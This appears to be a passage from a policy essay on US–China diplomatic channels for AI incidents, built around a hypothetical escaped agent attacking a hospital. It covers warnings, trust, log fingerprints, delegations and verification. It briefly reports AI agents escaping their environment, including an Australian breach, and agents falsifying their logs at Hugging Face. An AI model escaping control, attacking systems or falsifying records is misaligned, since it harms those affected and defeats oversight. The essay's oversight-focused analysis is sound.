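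When the victim of an attack notices it first, a message between governments can help the developer discover its own accident. The developer may not have noticed that its agent escaped, as happened in the Australian breach. If the message includes a few server addresses and the hour of the attack, the developer can search for those, which is far easier than reviewing every past run.

Suppose a developer finds a match by noon, shuts the agent down and identifies the software flaw it used. The United States tells China, whose engineers can see that the commands have stopped and can repair the flaw in the hospital's systems.

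### Would China believe it was an accident?

An unofficial exercise between American and Chinese experts suggests that a standing forum might not work. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the participants imagined that a faulty algorithm had caused one country's weapon to kill the other's pilot. They soon realised that neither government would believe this explanation when relations were tense.

American help could still shift Chinese suspicions. Suppose Chinese officials begin with a 30% belief that the attack was deliberate. They think the United States would help promptly 80% of the time if it was innocent, but only 40% of the time if it was guilty. If help arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack is

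(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 18%

If no help arrives, the chance rises to about 56%. A channel can therefore make a crisis worse if it leads one side to expect an answer and the other side doesn't respond.

The calculation depends on a guilty government being less likely to help than an innocent one. If both were equally likely to help, the suspicion would stay at 30%. Shutting down a server takes little effort, and an attacker who had finished might do it anyway. Revealing a previously unknown software flaw is more convincing, because an intelligence agency would usually want to keep that flaw for later use.

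If a criminal had instead downloaded the model, its developer might have no record of the attack, and the payment for the servers could be the best lead. If an American agency were responsible, the officials on the channel might deny it in good faith because nobody had told them, and no incident channel can do much about that.

The review should come weeks later, once the hospital is working again. Experts from both sides would compare the hospital's records with the developer's to work out how the agent escaped and where messages were delayed. But the company's lawyers might advise silence in case of a lawsuit, China might refuse to show hospital data, and the agent might have falsified its logs, as the agents did at Hugging Face. As a simple precaution, each side could send the other a digital fingerprint of its logs on the first day. This is a short code calculated from a file that changes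 if anyone later edits the file, but does not reveal the file's contents. It would not expose falsification that happened before the first day.

### Spying, leaks and bargaining

Some Americans openly value the talks as a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, as saying that talking gives the United States "visibility" into China's AI. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploiting them. Remarks like hers would give Chinese officials who read them a good reason to say very little in the talks.

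Both governments would learn something from any useful exchange, and each could decide what to disclose. An incident notice reveals much less than an inspection of a data centre. But by sending a notice in the hospital case, the United States would admit that one of its companies had an agent capable of the attack. A government might delay a warning to hide that, so the channel should require governments to share only the information the victim needs to stop the damage.

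Exchanging safety techniques is riskier. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, as a technology that benefited both the United States and the Soviet Union. But many AI safety techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make models more capable. An American company that explained an improvement in this method might help a Chinese rival build a better product.

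The Center for American Progress takes a different view of research on alignment and control, which it wants both countries to publish. It thinks American publication could be worthwhile even if China did not reciprocate, because safer Chinese models would also protect Americans. This argument is persuasive for a method of detecting when an agent has left its test environment, but less so for a general training method, whose commercial and military benefits could outweigh the gain in safety. The forum could begin with descriptions of failures and ways to test for them, which usually reveal less than training methods do.

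China might also demand concessions for taking part, or suspend the talks over an unrelated dispute. Elmgren and Koh argue that the best protection is for both governments to believe they benefit. They find some signs of this in China, whose 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics. Shared benefit would discourage a suspension, because a government that closes the channel also loses warnings about threats to its own hospitals. But leaders have accepted such losses before to show anger over Taiwan or a surveillance balloon.

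McGuire would respond with pressure rather than reassurance. The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite new chip restrictions, so pressure does not always end contact. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* described Xi's warmth as an attempt to stop further restrictions. If China attends AI talks mainly for that reason, it may lose interest once it concludes the restrictions will continue regardless.

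Before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster published what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions: that the two sides separate genuine security threats from commercial competition, and that the United States show that any rules also bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met, citing investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from 2028. That assessment seems generous, because the broadcaster called for public rules and the federal framework for testing models is still secret.

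### Getting the right people into the room

MacCarthy and Schonander blame the poor results in Geneva partly on mismatched delegations. They say the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society thinks both delegations relied on generalists. If Asia Society is right, the United States can't solve the problem just by asking China to send more engineers.

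It would also be hard to pair equivalent institutions. CAISI is a single agency, but China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that does no testing itself, although several of its member institutes do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist. The American side has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days.

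The governments could match people by task instead. Staff who analyse agent logs in one country could work with their counterparts in the other, and each pair would need a named official who could approve a response. Godek and Elmgren's subgroups would allow this. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He could still lead the dialogue and settle political disputes, but they would not be responsible for answering alerts.

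AI companies also have to be involved. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* saw the lack of private-sector involvement as a weakness of the alert plan. In the hospital case, for example, the agent's records belong to its developer. But companies might be poor judges of what to report, because they have commercial secrets to protect and mistakes they would rather not publicise.

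Companies can be useful without taking part in the diplomatic talks. Each government could require its largest developers to keep an engineer on call and hand over original records when an alert arrives. Kimmel suggests that the United States ask for public comments on what the dialogue should cover, as it did for a new US–China trade board. Public comments would bring in expertise at little cost, but they would not give officials access to a company's logs in an emergency.

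### Talking in place of acting

Kimmel notes that both governments may want to talk without acting. Talks can give leaders something to announce at a summit, make a country look responsible and delay binding rules. A standing forum could make it easier to stall because another meeting would always be scheduled.

The usual reply is that no better deal is available. Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. If neither government will slow down, talks on hospital alerts do not displace an agreement to do so. But the talks might weaken support for domestic rules if legislators believe that diplomats have the problem under control. One safeguard would be to give the forum deadlines, such as a working template by March and a joint exercise by June, so that inaction is obvious.

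Whether talks could slow AI development depends on what each government wants. The Center for American Progress argues that the two sides need only a shared understanding of the danger, not mutual trust. Suppose each government gets 4 if both slow down, 1 if both race, 0 if it slows down alone and 3 if it races alone. A government then does better by slowing down if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A forum might help by convincing each side that the other is also afraid. But even a government that intended to race would want the other to slow down, so assurances would be hard to believe.

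If racing alone yields 5 instead of 3, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the lake example, and agreeing on the danger isn't enough. American and Chinese officials have both described AI leadership as a national goal, so it would be rash to assume the lower payoff.

A quiet channel could also falsely reassure officials. Suppose 20 serious incidents in one country affect the other in a year. If developers notice half of them, report half of those to their government, and the government passes on half of those reports, the other country receives only two or three warnings. An official who assumed every serious incident was reported would badly underestimate the danger.

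The two sides could reduce this error by checking warnings against incidents that victims found themselves. If Chinese investigators traced ten break-ins to American agents and the United States had warned China about only three, the warnings would cover roughly 30% of the incidents that victims could find. They might cover a smaller share of the incidents that victims miss, but this estimate would still be far more useful than a count of warnings alone.

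### What each design could do without verification

Most of the designs include some work that would be worth doing even if neither side could check the other's general conduct.

| Design | Possible without verification | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh's channel | Quick warnings that engineers can test, and help in stopping an agent | Whether the other side reports most incidents, or caused one deliberately |
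| Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | The same, plus shared definitions and lessons from reviewing incidents together | Whether the records in a review are complete |
| MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange | Better tests that each country adopts for its own benefit | Whether the other country uses them on its unreleased models |
| Triolo's crisis mechanism | Emergency contacts and a list of forbidden acts | Whether either side secretly crosses a line |
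| McGuire's mutual constraints | Draft terms, and perhaps limits on acts that outsiders can see | Whether either side obeys limits on training or unreleased models |
| Center for American Progress' pacing plan | A red phone, a definition of serious threats and more published research | Whether either side has actually slowed down |

Red lines, like promises about cyber theft, are easier to check when they cover acts that leave traces. If the two countries banned the use of AI agents to disable hospitals, investigators could look for evidence of an attack, although they might still argue over who was responsible. A ban on developing an agent that could disable a hospital would be nearly impossible to check from abroad.

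MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange is the least vulnerable to cheating because neither side gives anything up in return for a promise. That also limits what it can achieve. A company that rejects a test as too slow or expensive will probably still reject it after hearing that a Chinese laboratory uses it, unless its own government insists.

Elmgren and Koh's channel is probably the best place to start, with Godek and Elmgren's reviews added early. The channel could help with an emergency that either country might face this year, and the reviews would give staff a reason to keep working together between emergencies. The two governments could test the channel before a real incident by running an exercise like the hospital case, without telling staff on either end what had caused the attack.
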